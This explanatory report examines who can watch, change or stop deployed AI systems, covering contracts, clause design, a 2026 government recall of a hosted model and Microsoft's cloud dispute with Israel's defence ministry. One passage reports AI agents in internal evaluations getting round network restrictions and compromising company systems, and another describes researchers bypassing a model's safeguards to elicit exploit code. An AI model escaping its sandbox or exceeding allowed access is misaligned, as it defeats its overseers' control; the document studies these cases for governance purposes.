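# How contracts, audit rights and incentives shape control of deployed AI systems

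## Who can watch, change or stop an AI system once it is in use?

Control over a deployed AI system is the ability to see what it does, change how it behaves, stop it, and penalise people who misuse it. A system is deployed once people rely on it for real work. Most organisations that use AI rent it rather than build it themselves, often through two or three intermediaries, and each company involved has only some of these abilities. Which abilities each company has depends partly on contracts, but also on software settings, where the model runs, and the law.

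A hospital might buy an AI assistant from a software company to help with triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency. A nurse types in symptoms and vital signs, and the assistant proposes an urgency category with a short reason. Each time, the software sends the nurse's text to a cloud company's data centre, where a model trained by a third company produces the answer.

The developer is the company that trained the model and decides how to release it. The host is the cloud company. The integrator is the software company, which builds another company's model into its own product and sells that product. The operator is the hospital, which uses the system for its own purposes (EU law says "deployer"), and the user is the nurse. The state can give orders to all of them. The patient has the most at stake but is usually not a party to any of the contracts, whatever duties the law gives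 the others.

### Four powers

Suppose that after an update the assistant begins to rate chest pain in older women as less urgent than it is. Nobody is well placed to notice. The nurse sees one patient at a time. The integrator may have ratings from dozens of hospitals, but it does not learn which patients were having a heart attack. The hospital learns this a few days later, but the information is in a different database. The developer may be able to read the text its model processes, but without knowing that it came from a triage desk.

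Changing the system is a separate power. The developer can retrain the model or adjust the filters around it. The integrator can rewrite the standing instructions that its product sends with every case, or switch to a different model. The hospital can probably do little more than change a threshold or tell its nurses to ignore the tool for chest pain.

More parties can stop the system than can repair it. The hospital can switch the assistant off, the integrator can withdraw the product, the host can block access and the developer can disable the model. Switching off the assistant affects one emergency department, but disabling the model affects every customer of every integrator that uses the model, and most of those customers use it for something other than chest pain.

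Penalties matter when people are at fault. Suppose the hospital uses the assistant to turn away uninsured patients, which the developer's usage policy (its rules on permitted and forbidden uses) prohibits. The developer can close the account, but the account belongs to the integrator, so the integrator's other hospitals would lose the assistant too. The integrator can end its contract with that hospital if it finds out and is willing to lose the customer. The state can fine the hospital. A contract may name who decides in such a case. The power to decide in cases the contract does not cover is called residual control.

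### Five deployment arrangements

Who can watch, change or stop an AI system depends mostly on where the model runs and who has a copy of it. An operator's software can send each request directly to the developer's servers through the developer's programming interface. The operator can instead use the model through an account with a cloud company, which runs the model on its own machines and never gives the operator a copy. An integrator can offer its own product that uses the model. A developer can license a copy to run on the customer's machines, or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to compute its output, for anyone to download.

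| Arrangement | Who can see | Who can change | Who can stop | Who can penalise misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's interface | Operator; developer, within its data-retention terms | Developer; operator only through instructions and settings | Developer, for one customer or all; operator, for itself | Developer, by closing the account; state |
| Customer's cloud account | Operator; host and developer as far as retention settings allow | Developer supplies versions; operator picks one and adds filters | Host, including at the developer's request; operator, for itself | Host, by closing the account; developer, through the host; state |
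| Integrator's product | Integrator; operator sees what the product displays; developer sees the integrator's traffic at most | Integrator; developer, underneath it | Integrator, host or developer; operator, by giving up the product | Integrator against the operator; developer against the integrator; state |
| Customer's own machines | Operator | Operator, as far as the licence allows; developer only by offering updates | Operator; developer mostly through a legal claim | Developer, under the licence; state |
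| Openly released weights | Whoever runs a copy | Whoever runs a copy | Each holder, for its own copy | State or developer, against holders they can find |

A contract can change most of these starting positions. The arrangements are also layered. The hospital uses an integrator's product, which runs on the integrator's cloud account, so the hospital inherits whatever terms the integrator agreed to with the cloud provider.

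The terms a company inherits when it uses a model through a cloud host can change quickly. On June 9, 2026, the developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered the model through two routes (AWS, 2026): Bedrock, Amazon's own service for hosting models, and a platform on AWS that Anthropic operates. Bedrock customers who used Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days, subject to human review, according to the security research firm Securosis. Yet AWS's announcement had presented Bedrock as the route that keeps customers' data inside AWS. Bedrock customers choose a retention mode, and AWS documentation says that in the mode called "none" the host stores nothing durably and passes nothing to the developer. For Fable 5, however, AWS listed only one permitted mode, "provider_data_share". Anthropic wanted the data to catch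 new kinds of attack. AWS maintained that customers always control their retention policy, though Bedrock customers could refuse these terms only by not using the model there.

By September, the ability to review customer data had moved to Amazon. The successor model, Fable 5.1, required a different mode, in which AWS keeps the data for up to 30 days, Amazon staff may review it, and AWS does not share it with the developer (HKU SPACE, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, a copy of the AWS announcement). Anthropic and AWS were also preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, an option that AWS (2026) said would let eligible customers keep their data in a cloud environment they control. Until that option was ready, Anthropic offered eligible customers a temporary exemption from retention for "their own internal business applications". That wording fits a tool the hospital builds for itself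 better than a product it buys from an integrator.

So within about four months, a nurse's notes could have been read first by the developer, then by the host, and then possibly by neither. The integrator held the cloud account, so it would have made the choice each time. The hospital might have learned of the choice from a revised privacy annex, or not at all.

An operator may not know which model it depends on. *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* (Goodwin and Salem, 2026) describes this problem in the US government, where Anthropic's Claude runs underneath Microsoft's Copilot, Amazon's Bedrock and the platforms of Palantir, a contractor whose software the military also uses. An agency that wants to stop using Claude first has to find where it is used. Software that programmers wrote with Claude's help is even harder to trace because it looks like any other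 code.

### What counts as control

Each box in the table records an ability that a party has, which is less than control in any demanding sense. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026), a paper on the governance of AI laboratories, defines control as a working capacity held by identifiable people and institutions. They must be able to notice a serious problem, contest the decision behind it, and prevent, interrupt or limit the action in time to change the outcome. They must also answer for it if they should have acted and did not. An outside evaluator who can warn and publish but cannot halt anything does not have control under this definition.

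The paper separates technical control, which is whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop the system, from institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should. Institutional control depends on technical control, because an order to stop the system has no effect if no one can carry it out. Technical control can exist without institutional control, however, and a working off switch may then go unused for years.

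An IT administrator at the hospital can disable the assistant in a minute, but at three in the morning the administrator does not know that anything is wrong. The nurse who has begun to suspect the ratings has no authority to turn them off for the department. The medical director has that authority but is asleep, and will want figures that nobody has compiled. The integrator could compile some of them, but its staff lack independence because they would be recommending the suspension of their own product. The ratings continue because no single party has the access, information and authority needed to stop them.

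Rosenbacke and colleagues' main example comes from inside a developer, OpenAI. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) in OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations got round network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. OpenAI took about two months to get from the first signs to an adequate assessment, even though it had full access to its own machines and every right to shut the agents down. Because this happened in evaluations and not in a product customers were using, it is weak evidence of how long a hospital would take. But an operator with less access and less expertise would probably not be faster.

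Authority can also go unused even when those who hold it have the information they need. The paper's example is the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, which had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it. FINMA used many of those powers but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

For operators, the paper recommends a record of who acted on a model's output and who could have overruled it. For agents, it adds a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date. It cites a survey in which 82 per cent of organisations found agents running that nobody had approved, but a vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, and the paper treats the figure as rough. It also concedes that the theories it draws on do not establish that its measures would work.

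Their definition builds accountability into control, which is awkward because a party can have the power to stop a system without answering to anyone for how it uses that power. It seems clearer to ask three separate questions, which had quite different answers in June 2026: whether someone can stop the system, whether they know enough to do it well, and whether they answer for the decision.

### The state as a party: June 2026

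The US government had Fable 5 withdrawn three days after it went on sale. It also had Claude Mythos 5 withdrawn, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards that Anthropic supplied only to selected security partners. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the order came from the Commerce Department. The department used export controls, the rules on what US companies may send abroad, to bar all foreign nationals inside or outside the country from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

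On its face, the order did not cover American users. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. It then asked Amazon to do the same, and Reuters' *BRIEF-AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* carried Amazon's notice that access would end for all users in all regions. Products built on the model were also affected. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026), a trade-press account and not a strong source, reported that GitHub's programming assistant lost the model at once. Running sessions reportedly failed, and new requests were switched to a substitute without notice. If that is right, the silent substitution should worry the hospital more than an outright failure would. Nurses would go back to the paper protocol if the triage assistant stopped working, but after a silent change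 of model they would keep receiving ratings that nobody has tested.

InfoQ (2026) pointed out that teams which had enabled data sharing across their AWS accounts during those three days now had to turn it off themselves, because the setting stayed on after the model was gone.

Tech Policy Press suggested that governments may find access to a cloud-hosted capability harder to regulate than downloadable software. The June order supports this only in part. The model was available through only a few interfaces, and the companies running them complied, so they quickly cut off access worldwide. But they had no way to cut off only the people the government had named.

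According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the decision was triggered by a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around the model's safeguards. Their method led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. The host's parent company had therefore detected the problem, rather than the developer or the state. Anthropic later tested the same tasks on other models and found that all of them, including its small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, but it named the models, so the claim is easy to check. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter. On the public record, the case for an emergency recall looks weak, though officials may have known things they did not publish.

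Restoring the models took longer than shutting them off. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones, and reported that it stopped the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding work. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. On June 26 the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's notice referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models now presented. Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services on July 1. Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to re-enable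 access through those providers, so a hospital at the end of the chain would have been among the last to recover.

The government's power to stop the model had thus become a way to change it. The government did not write the classifier, but the model behaved differently when it returned, and Anthropic had negotiated the terms of that return with the department that had removed it. It is unclear exactly what satisfied the department. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that nobody outside knew what Anthropic had changed to address access by foreign nationals, the stated subject of the order.

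The department's legal authority for the order is also in doubt, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The order was an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a certain export. US rules treat the release of technology or source code to a foreigner on American soil as an export. But Fable 5's users receive only answers to their questions, never its weights or code, and the department's own earlier guidance held that potential access alone is not a release. The government's best reply is probably that a rival could extract some of Fable 5's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on huge numbers of Fable 5's answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because the rule on releases to foreigners exempts compiled software, even though engineers can reverse-engineer it with enough work.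 A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, and the department withdrew the controls a week later.

### A licensing system in all but name?

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a "voluntary framework" for the most capable models, which expressly denied creating any mandatory licence or pre-approval. After the Fable 5 withdrawal, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners on June 26 at the government's request. The same day, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing regime. Adam Conner, of the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, reached the same conclusion in August. His fullest statement of the argument, the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that no single step amounts to licensing,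 but that a developer that has watched a competitor lose its best model overnight will treat a request as an instruction. He cites a July 8 report that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

One order and one request are limited evidence of a system, though they would probably be enough to influence a developer deciding whether to refuse. The arrangement lacks the protections that licensing gives applicants, namely a published standard, a deadline and a route of appeal. In October the administration had still not released the framework. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) listed what this left unsettled, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the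 same. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Both object to the lack of accountability. In June the government could stop a deployed system within hours, using information it did not have to disclose and rules that no one outside government could read.

Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish a model's weights, and that export controls then work only at particular chokepoints. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the US federal government little room to regulate such models. A hospital running an open model on its own server would have noticed nothing on June 12. It also would not have received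 a new classifier at the end of the month unless its staff had found, tested and installed one.

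## How does a contract control the use of an AI system, and where does it fail?

Each company in the chain has some power to watch, change or stop an AI system, and its contracts give it reasons to use that power or to hold back. In the triage example, the hospital has signed one contract, with the integrator, and the integrator has others with the cloud host and perhaps the developer. The hospital and the developer may have no contract with each other, so the developer's rules reach the nurse only if every company in between passes them on.

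### What each clause makes a party do

The customer usually promises in the contract to follow the developer's usage policy, often in whatever version is currently on the developer's website. If the policy forbids using the model to deny people emergency care, an integrator that builds the model into a product for hospitals must follow that rule in the product. A flow-down clause also requires the integrator to include the rule in its contracts with hospitals. If the integrator leaves it out, a hospital that breaks the rule does not breach its contract, and the developer has recourse only against the integrator.

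Hospitals also want to pass duties up the supply chain, to the vendor and its subcontractors. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) advises customers to demand the right to approve the vendor's subcontractors and to have the vendor bind them to the same duties. The model clauses in *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services*, by Bridge, Costales and colleagues, define these subcontractors to include any cloud company or model developer that handles the customer's data. But a single hospital has little hope of getting a large developer to accept its terms, so the integrator may owe the hospital duties that the developer never accepted.

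One deal can consist of a main agreement, an order form, a data annex and several web pages. An order-of-precedence clause ranks these documents in case they conflict. If the order form promises the hospital 60 days' warning of a new model, but the integrator's online terms allow changes at any time, the ranking determines which the hospital can rely on. But the clause ranks only the documents within one contract. If the developer retires a model on 30 days' notice, as its contract with the integrator allows, the integrator breaks its 60-day promise to the hospital.

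That 60-day promise is a notice-of-change clause, which gives the hospital time to rerun its tests before nurses start using the new model. These clauses tend to cover only "material" changes. An update that leaves average accuracy unchanged but lowers the urgency it assigns to chest pain in older women may look immaterial to a company that sees only averages. National Law Review advises customers to monitor performance themselves, since a rise in errors may be a sign of an undisclosed update.

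A logging clause requires a party to keep records, and should specify which records and for how long. To investigate the chest-pain ratings, someone would need the text of each case, the rating, the version of the model that produced it and what the nurse then did. The integrator can record all of these except the nurse's decision, which only the hospital knows. If the integrator deletes its logs after 30 days and a family complains after six months, the hospital will have a record of what the nurse did but not the integrator's record of the rating and the model version.

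An incident notice clause requires a party to report incidents within a set time, so the definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. The notice clause in the toolkit by Bridge and colleagues covers two kinds. A "Security Event" is unauthorised access to the customer's data or a breach of the systems that hold it. An "AI Security Incident" includes attacks such as prompt injection (hiding instructions in the text a model reads), theft of the model, and leaks of one customer's data to another. The chest-pain error fits neither definition, because nobody attacked anything and no data leaked. The toolkit covers accuracy in a separate exhibit, with targets and service credits. If a hospital copied only the incident clause, its supplier could know about the ratings and have no duty under that clause to report them.

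Suspension and termination clauses let a party stop supplying or using an AI system. A supplier can typically suspend access immediately on suspicion, while it investigates. Termination ends the contract and tends to require a warning and time for the other side to fix the problem. A sudden suspension could disrupt an emergency department, so the department will want a warning and a tested fallback, while the developer wants to be able to act within minutes. National Law Review recommends that customers get their own right to leave after safety failures, and help moving to another product. It also lists "model rollback", a return to an earlier version, among the remedies to ask for. Rollback would probably help the hospital most with the chest-pain error, but the integrator can deliver it only while the developer still offers the old version.

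The remaining clauses divide losses between the parties. An indemnity obliges one party to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other. The guide tells customers to insist on indemnities for intellectual property claims and data breaches. It recommends one for biased or inaccurate output only "if possible", and notes that vendors may refuse. Inaccurate output is the hospital's main risk, so the hospital could have the other indemnities and still have to pay for a missed heart attack itself. The integrator will also point out that the nurse made the final decision. The guide suggests agreeing in advance how a human's final decision affects the vendor's liability.

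A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other, typically to some multiple of the fees. Suppose the hospital pays $100,000 a year, the cap equals one year's fees, and a family wins $2 million from the hospital. The hospital can recover $100,000 at most. The guide would have it negotiate a higher cap for the worst kinds of harm and keep indemnities outside the cap. (Whether caps make suppliers careless is a matter of incentives, which a later section covers.)

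### One breach, from start to finish

Suppose the developer's policy forbids using the model to deny people emergency care because they cannot pay, and the integrator has copied the rule into its contract with the hospital. In January the hospital starts checking the insurance of every patient the assistant rates as non-urgent and sending away the uninsured, about 40 a month.

The hospital may dispute that this use is forbidden, since the assistant still rates urgency and a clerk at the front desk decides who stays. The policy may not specify how closely the rating and the refusal must be connected for the hospital to be "using the model" to deny care.

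The developer would not see a difference in the traffic either, even by reading every case, because the insurance check happens in another system. The symptoms and ratings are the same as in December, so better monitoring of the model would not help. Somebody who knows what happens at the front desk has to tell the integrator, and in this example a nurse does so in April.

The integrator now needs evidence. Its own logs record which patients got a non-urgent rating, but not who was uninsured or who went home untreated. The hospital holds those records and has a respectable reason to withhold them, which is patient confidentiality. An audit right helps if it covers these records. The integrator also has a reason not to press hard for them, because proof would oblige it to act against a paying customer. In this example, it has enough evidence by the end of May.

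It sends a formal notice, and the contract gives the hospital 30 days to cure the breach. The hospital stops on the twenty-ninth day, after turning away about 240 people. Under the contract, the matter may then be over, because the hospital has complied with the notice.

If the integrator sues anyway, contract damages ordinarily cover only its own loss, and it lost nothing when the hospital sent patients home. It collected its fees for all 240 ratings, and so did the developer. The patients lost something, but they did not sign the contract. Any award would also come long after they went home.

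A court order to stop could come sooner, but the court would want much the same evidence. Suspension is the remedy that could have made a difference in April, when the integrator had only the nurse's word. But the integrator would have had to take a triage tool away from an emergency department because of one complaint. If the nurse was wrong, the integrator would have put patients at risk and perhaps broken its own contract, so a supplier might understandably wait.

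### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In September 2025 Microsoft took most of these steps with a much larger customer, Israel's defence ministry, to which it sold cloud storage, AI services and language translation on what it called standard commercial terms. The Associated Press had reported in February that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had risen sharply after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm for further fact-finding. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that the reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and found no evidence that the ministry had broken the company's terms.

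In the same statement, Microsoft acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, and that it had no view of the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied. Its finding of "no evidence" therefore did not cover what happened on those systems.

On August 6 the Guardian and two partner outlets published an investigation. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, had been storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. The documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July, the equivalent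 of about 200 million hours of audio. It was unclear how much of this data belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes.

Microsoft replied that it had never known about such surveillance. An intelligence source doubted that this was true of managers at its Israeli subsidiary, who had heard that the unit was running out of server space and that the files were audio. "You don't have to be a genius to figure it out," the source said. Microsoft's engineers had worked with the unit daily, and internal documents from 2023 forecast hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue over five years. Even if nobody at Microsoft knew about the surveillance, few people there had much incentive to ask about it.

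Microsoft opened a second review on August 15, under the law firm Covington & Burling. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to staff on September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, explained that the reviewers never opened the ministry's content, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. They worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, emails and internal messages. They found support for "elements" of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. That finding is hard to reconcile with an army spokesperson's statement to reporters in August that Microsoft was not working with the army on storing or processing data.

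Business records can show that a customer rents a lot of storage in the Netherlands, but not what the customer keeps there. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that its sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. The same set of promises therefore forbade mass surveillance and prevented Microsoft from looking for it. The storage reportedly began in 2022, and Microsoft acted seven weeks after the article appeared, so detection was by far the slowest step.

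Microsoft acted on partial evidence. It disabled specified subscriptions, including particular storage and AI services, and left the rest of the ministry's contract running. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published the following year, adds that the ministry had a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. This was sensible because Microsoft could not establish what the files contained, whereas the ministry could and now had a reason to. The summary does not mention the ministry showing compliance, and Covington's factual findings did not change.

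It is doubtful that the cut-off reduced the surveillance. Smith did not name the unit, and Microsoft declined to tell the Associated Press whether it was Unit 8200, or how Microsoft would stop the military from moving the work to one of the military's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions (*Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*, 2025). *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) cites Israeli press reports in which military officials claimed that the unit had expected the move, backed up the data and lost no operational capability. Those officials had an obvious interest in playing down the damage, but they may well have been right, because Microsoft's own summary repeats press reports that the ministry planned to transfer the data to a competitor's cloud.

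Microsoft then announced five changes. It would review national security contracts more carefully before signing them, re-examine how its staff abroad handle security clearances, revisit its policies when circumstances change, give employees more guidance, and add a channel for them to report concerns, anonymously if they wish. None of these lets Microsoft see more of what customers store. Microsoft employees were among the reporters' sources, though, so the new channel might help the company learn of the next such case before a newspaper does.

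### When the contract is silent

Microsoft said in May 2025 that its terms prohibited any use that "inflicts harm on individuals or organizations". Taken literally, this rule would make it almost impossible for a defence ministry to use the service for its main business. Microsoft evidently did not read the rule that way, because it sold to the ministry for years without objection. It decided which harms counted, and these included mass surveillance of civilians, which it said in August 2025, before it disabled anything, that its standard terms prohibited. Berger asks where the line would fall for other products, such as Word or Excel, if an intelligence unit used them in the same programme. The published accounts of Microsoft's terms do not make this clear, so Microsoft would have to decide that too.

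Economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete. Grossman and Hart, in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), distinguish the specific rights that a contract lists from the residual rights over everything it leaves out. Listing every right would be expensive, so it can make sense for one party to buy all the residual rights over an asset, which in their theory is what owning it means. But the other party then loses those rights and some of its reason to invest.

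Suppose the hospital could spend $40,000 on testing the triage assistant against its own past cases, and the results would be worth $60,000 to it as long as the model stays the same. The contract does not settle who decides when the model changes. If the developer decides, it can wait until the hospital has spent the money and then threaten to retire the model. If the two sides then bargain and split the $60,000 evenly, the hospital gets $30,000 for the $40,000 it spent, so a hospital that expects this will not run the tests. If the hospital decides, it keeps the full $60,000, which is more than the tests cost, so it has reason to run them.

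Suppose the developer could spend $50,000 on a safeguard worth $80,000, which works only if the hospital gives up the old model. If the developer controls updates, it can charge the full value and gain $30,000. If the hospital can refuse updates, the developer would get only $40,000 by bargaining, which is less than the cost, so it does not build the safeguard. Either way, one useful investment is lost. Grossman and Hart would give control to the party whose investment gains more from it. In this example, that means the developer, because the safeguard yields $30,000 after costs and the tests yield only $20,000. If the tests yielded more, it would be the hospital. The parties could also fill the gap in the contract by adding a specific right, such as a promise to keep one version of the model available for a year.

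Hart published a second article on the subject with John Moore in 1990, as Moore recalls in *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986*. Their *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* treats ownership as the power to shut other people out of an asset. Anyone who needs the asset for their work then has to stay on good terms with its owner, whether or not they have a contract. An integrator is in much the same position. Their argument also implies that assets which are useless apart should have one owner. The triage assistant needs a model, a data centre, a product and patient data, which have four different owners. This arrangement may survive partly because most of these parts are replaceable. An integrator that can switch models within a month has less to fear from any one developer.

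The theory only partly fits hosted AI, because the company that owns a model may not run it, and whoever runs the machines has the practical power to shut someone out. Microsoft owns the rights to the software it licenses, but it cannot see what customers do with that software on their own servers and would have trouble stopping them. Anthropic owned Fable 5 in June 2026, but it had to ask Amazon to cut off Amazon's customers.

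In models of this type, the two sides usually know what is going on, even when they could not prove it to a court. Microsoft, however, learned the important facts from a newspaper, although it ran the servers. The ministry also owned the data and could move it elsewhere, so it probably lost little more than time and money when it was shut out of Azure.

Berger expects such a case to make security agencies more reluctant to rely on private companies that can cut them off, especially foreign ones. If the agencies moved the work to their own servers, they would regain what the theory calls residual control, and no supplier could see or stop the work. A supplier that often uses its power to cut customers off may therefore lose some of that power, at least over customers that can afford to leave.

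In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare the objective that designers give an AI system to an incomplete contract, since nobody can specify the right behaviour for every situation. In contracts between people, shared norms fill many of the gaps. A worker whose contract mentions only moving boxes quickly still walks around a vase in the way, because the worker knows what the employer would want and what other people would think of the damage. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems will need some way of drawing on the same norms.

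The integrator's standing instructions to the triage model have gaps too. The integrator may tell the model to rate urgency by symptoms and vital signs, but not what to do when a patient's account contradicts the measurements. The model will still produce a rating, which will depend largely on how the developer trained it. The developer therefore fills gaps in instructions it has never read, for a hospital it may not know exists. Unlike a worker, a model does not pay damages or lose its job, so any penalty has to fall on one of the companies.

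### People outside the contract

A contract generally gives rights only to the parties who sign it, a rule that English lawyers call privity. Courts in many countries make an exception when the parties meant to give an outsider rights under it. An outsider who would merely have benefited if the parties had kept their promises usually has no such rights, and commercial contracts often expressly exclude claims by outsiders. The uninsured patients would have been better off if the hospital had followed the usage policy, but that alone would probably not let them enforce it, and they may not know it exists.

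The Palestinians whose calls the unit recorded were in the same position. Microsoft's terms prohibited the mass surveillance of civilians, but the ministry made that promise to Microsoft. Microsoft could enforce it, overlook it or settle for disabling a few subscriptions without having to ask the people recorded. Its published statements do not mention notifying or compensating them, or demanding that the ministry delete the files, which the ministry was apparently free to take to another provider.

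Outsiders who want a remedy have to seek it in legislation or the general law on causing harm. According to +972 Magazine, Israel's Justice Ministry warned in a 2022 legal opinion that laws like those in France and Germany, which require companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations, could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. Officials also worried that lawsuits might force cloud companies to hand over the stored data. The reported warnings did not concern Microsoft's terms of service.

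## What protections do AI contracts contain in practice?

Finding out what protections buyers actually get requires reading signed contracts, because legal guides and model clauses only describe what a buyer could ask for. Public bodies' contracts are the easiest to obtain.

Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, sorted 3,771 provisions from 215 AI contracts in Utah, California and Florida. They classed 77 per cent as boilerplate, the standard wording that appears in almost any contract. Another 5.3 per cent concerned transparency, which includes audit rights and reporting duties. Cybersecurity accounted for 3.0 per cent, and fairness and accountability, which includes testing for bias, for 2.4 per cent. The article does not explain the remaining 12 per cent or so. (Its introduction refers to "thousands" of contracts, but the counts come from these 215.)

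The average contract had 17 or 18 provisions. Only about 90 provisions in the sample dealt with fairness and accountability, so more than half of the contracts had none. About 200 dealt with transparency, slightly less than one per contract.

Such counts don't measure how strong a clause is. Suppose one state's contract lets it test the vendor's system at any time and stop paying if the system fails, while another state's contract entitles it to five annual reports that the vendor writes about itself. The second contract has five transparency provisions and the first has only one, but the first state is much better protected. The shares also fall when lawyers add boilerplate, even if nobody's protection changes. Kim and Kesari count indemnities as boilerplate, although an indemnity can decide who pays when a patient or benefit claimant sues. The study is therefore good evidence that many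 contracts lack AI-specific terms, but weak evidence about the quality of the terms that exist.

A weak contract can also last a long time. Kim and Kesari found that contracts ran for an average of seven years in a larger dataset of 621 state AI contracts, which the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, compiled in 2023. A seven-year contract signed in early 2020 would run until early 2027 on terms agreed almost three years before ChatGPT appeared.

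More than four in five of EPIC's contracts came through ValuePoint, a shared purchasing programme of the states' procurement officials. One lead state holds the competition and negotiates the terms, and other states and local governments can adopt the result without repeating the process. If the triage hospital belonged to a state university, it might buy its assistant this way. The lead state has more bargaining power than it would alone, so the programme could spread good terms as easily as bad ones. But if the lead state doesn't ask for an audit right, dozens of other buyers may also go without one.

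### Michigan's fraud detector

In 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency hired Fast Enterprises to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which searched benefit claims for fraud. By 2015 it had wrongly accused either 34,000 or 40,000 people, as Kim and Kesari give both figures. They also give two prices for the contract, $47 million and $52 million. The lower price fits better with their total of just over $125 million for this contract and its replacement. They report a false-positive rate of 93 per cent, which presumably means that 93 per cent of the fraud findings were wrong. A class action ended in a $20 million settlement, or $500 per person for 40,000 people.

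The contract had no meaningful terms on algorithmic transparency, bias testing or independent performance audits. Kim and Kesari argue that such terms could have exposed the error rate before it did so much damage. This is plausible, but the agency probably did not need the vendor's permission to check. It handled the claims, so its staff could have picked 20 fraud findings at random and reviewed them by hand. At that error rate, 18 or 19 of the 20 would have been wrong. An audit right would have helped only if someone at the agency had wanted to use it. Requiring the vendor to test the system before launch and hand over the results might have helped more.

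In 2022 Michigan replaced MiDAS with a system from the consulting firm Deloitte, at a projected cost of about $78 million over ten years. The replacement contract is better evidence of how states negotiate, because by then Michigan had good reason to ask for testing and audits. According to Kim and Kesari, the new contract also had no meaningful terms on either one.

Other states could not explain their own decisions. Arkansas could not give the details of a model it used to determine Medicaid benefits. An Idaho agency refused to disclose its formula for allocating benefits, saying it was a vendor's trade secret.

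### What private customers get

Companies rarely publish the contracts they sign, so there is less evidence on private buyers. Some of it comes from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies technology contracts. *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, Mack's post for Stanford Law School's CodeX centre, uses TermScout's data to compare AI vendors' contracts with ordinary contracts for software that customers rent online. PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* adds the market average for intellectual property indemnities.

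| Term | AI vendors | Comparison contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor claims rights to customer data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |
| Vendor caps its own liability | 88% | 81% |
| Contract caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Vendor covers outsiders' intellectual property claims | 33% | 58% |
| Vendor warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Vendor promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

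Eighty-eight per cent of AI vendors cap their liability at some amount. Most online software contracts set the cap at 12 months' fees, according to TermScout's *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist*. AI vendors use caps only slightly more often than other software companies, so the practice is mostly a habit of the software industry.

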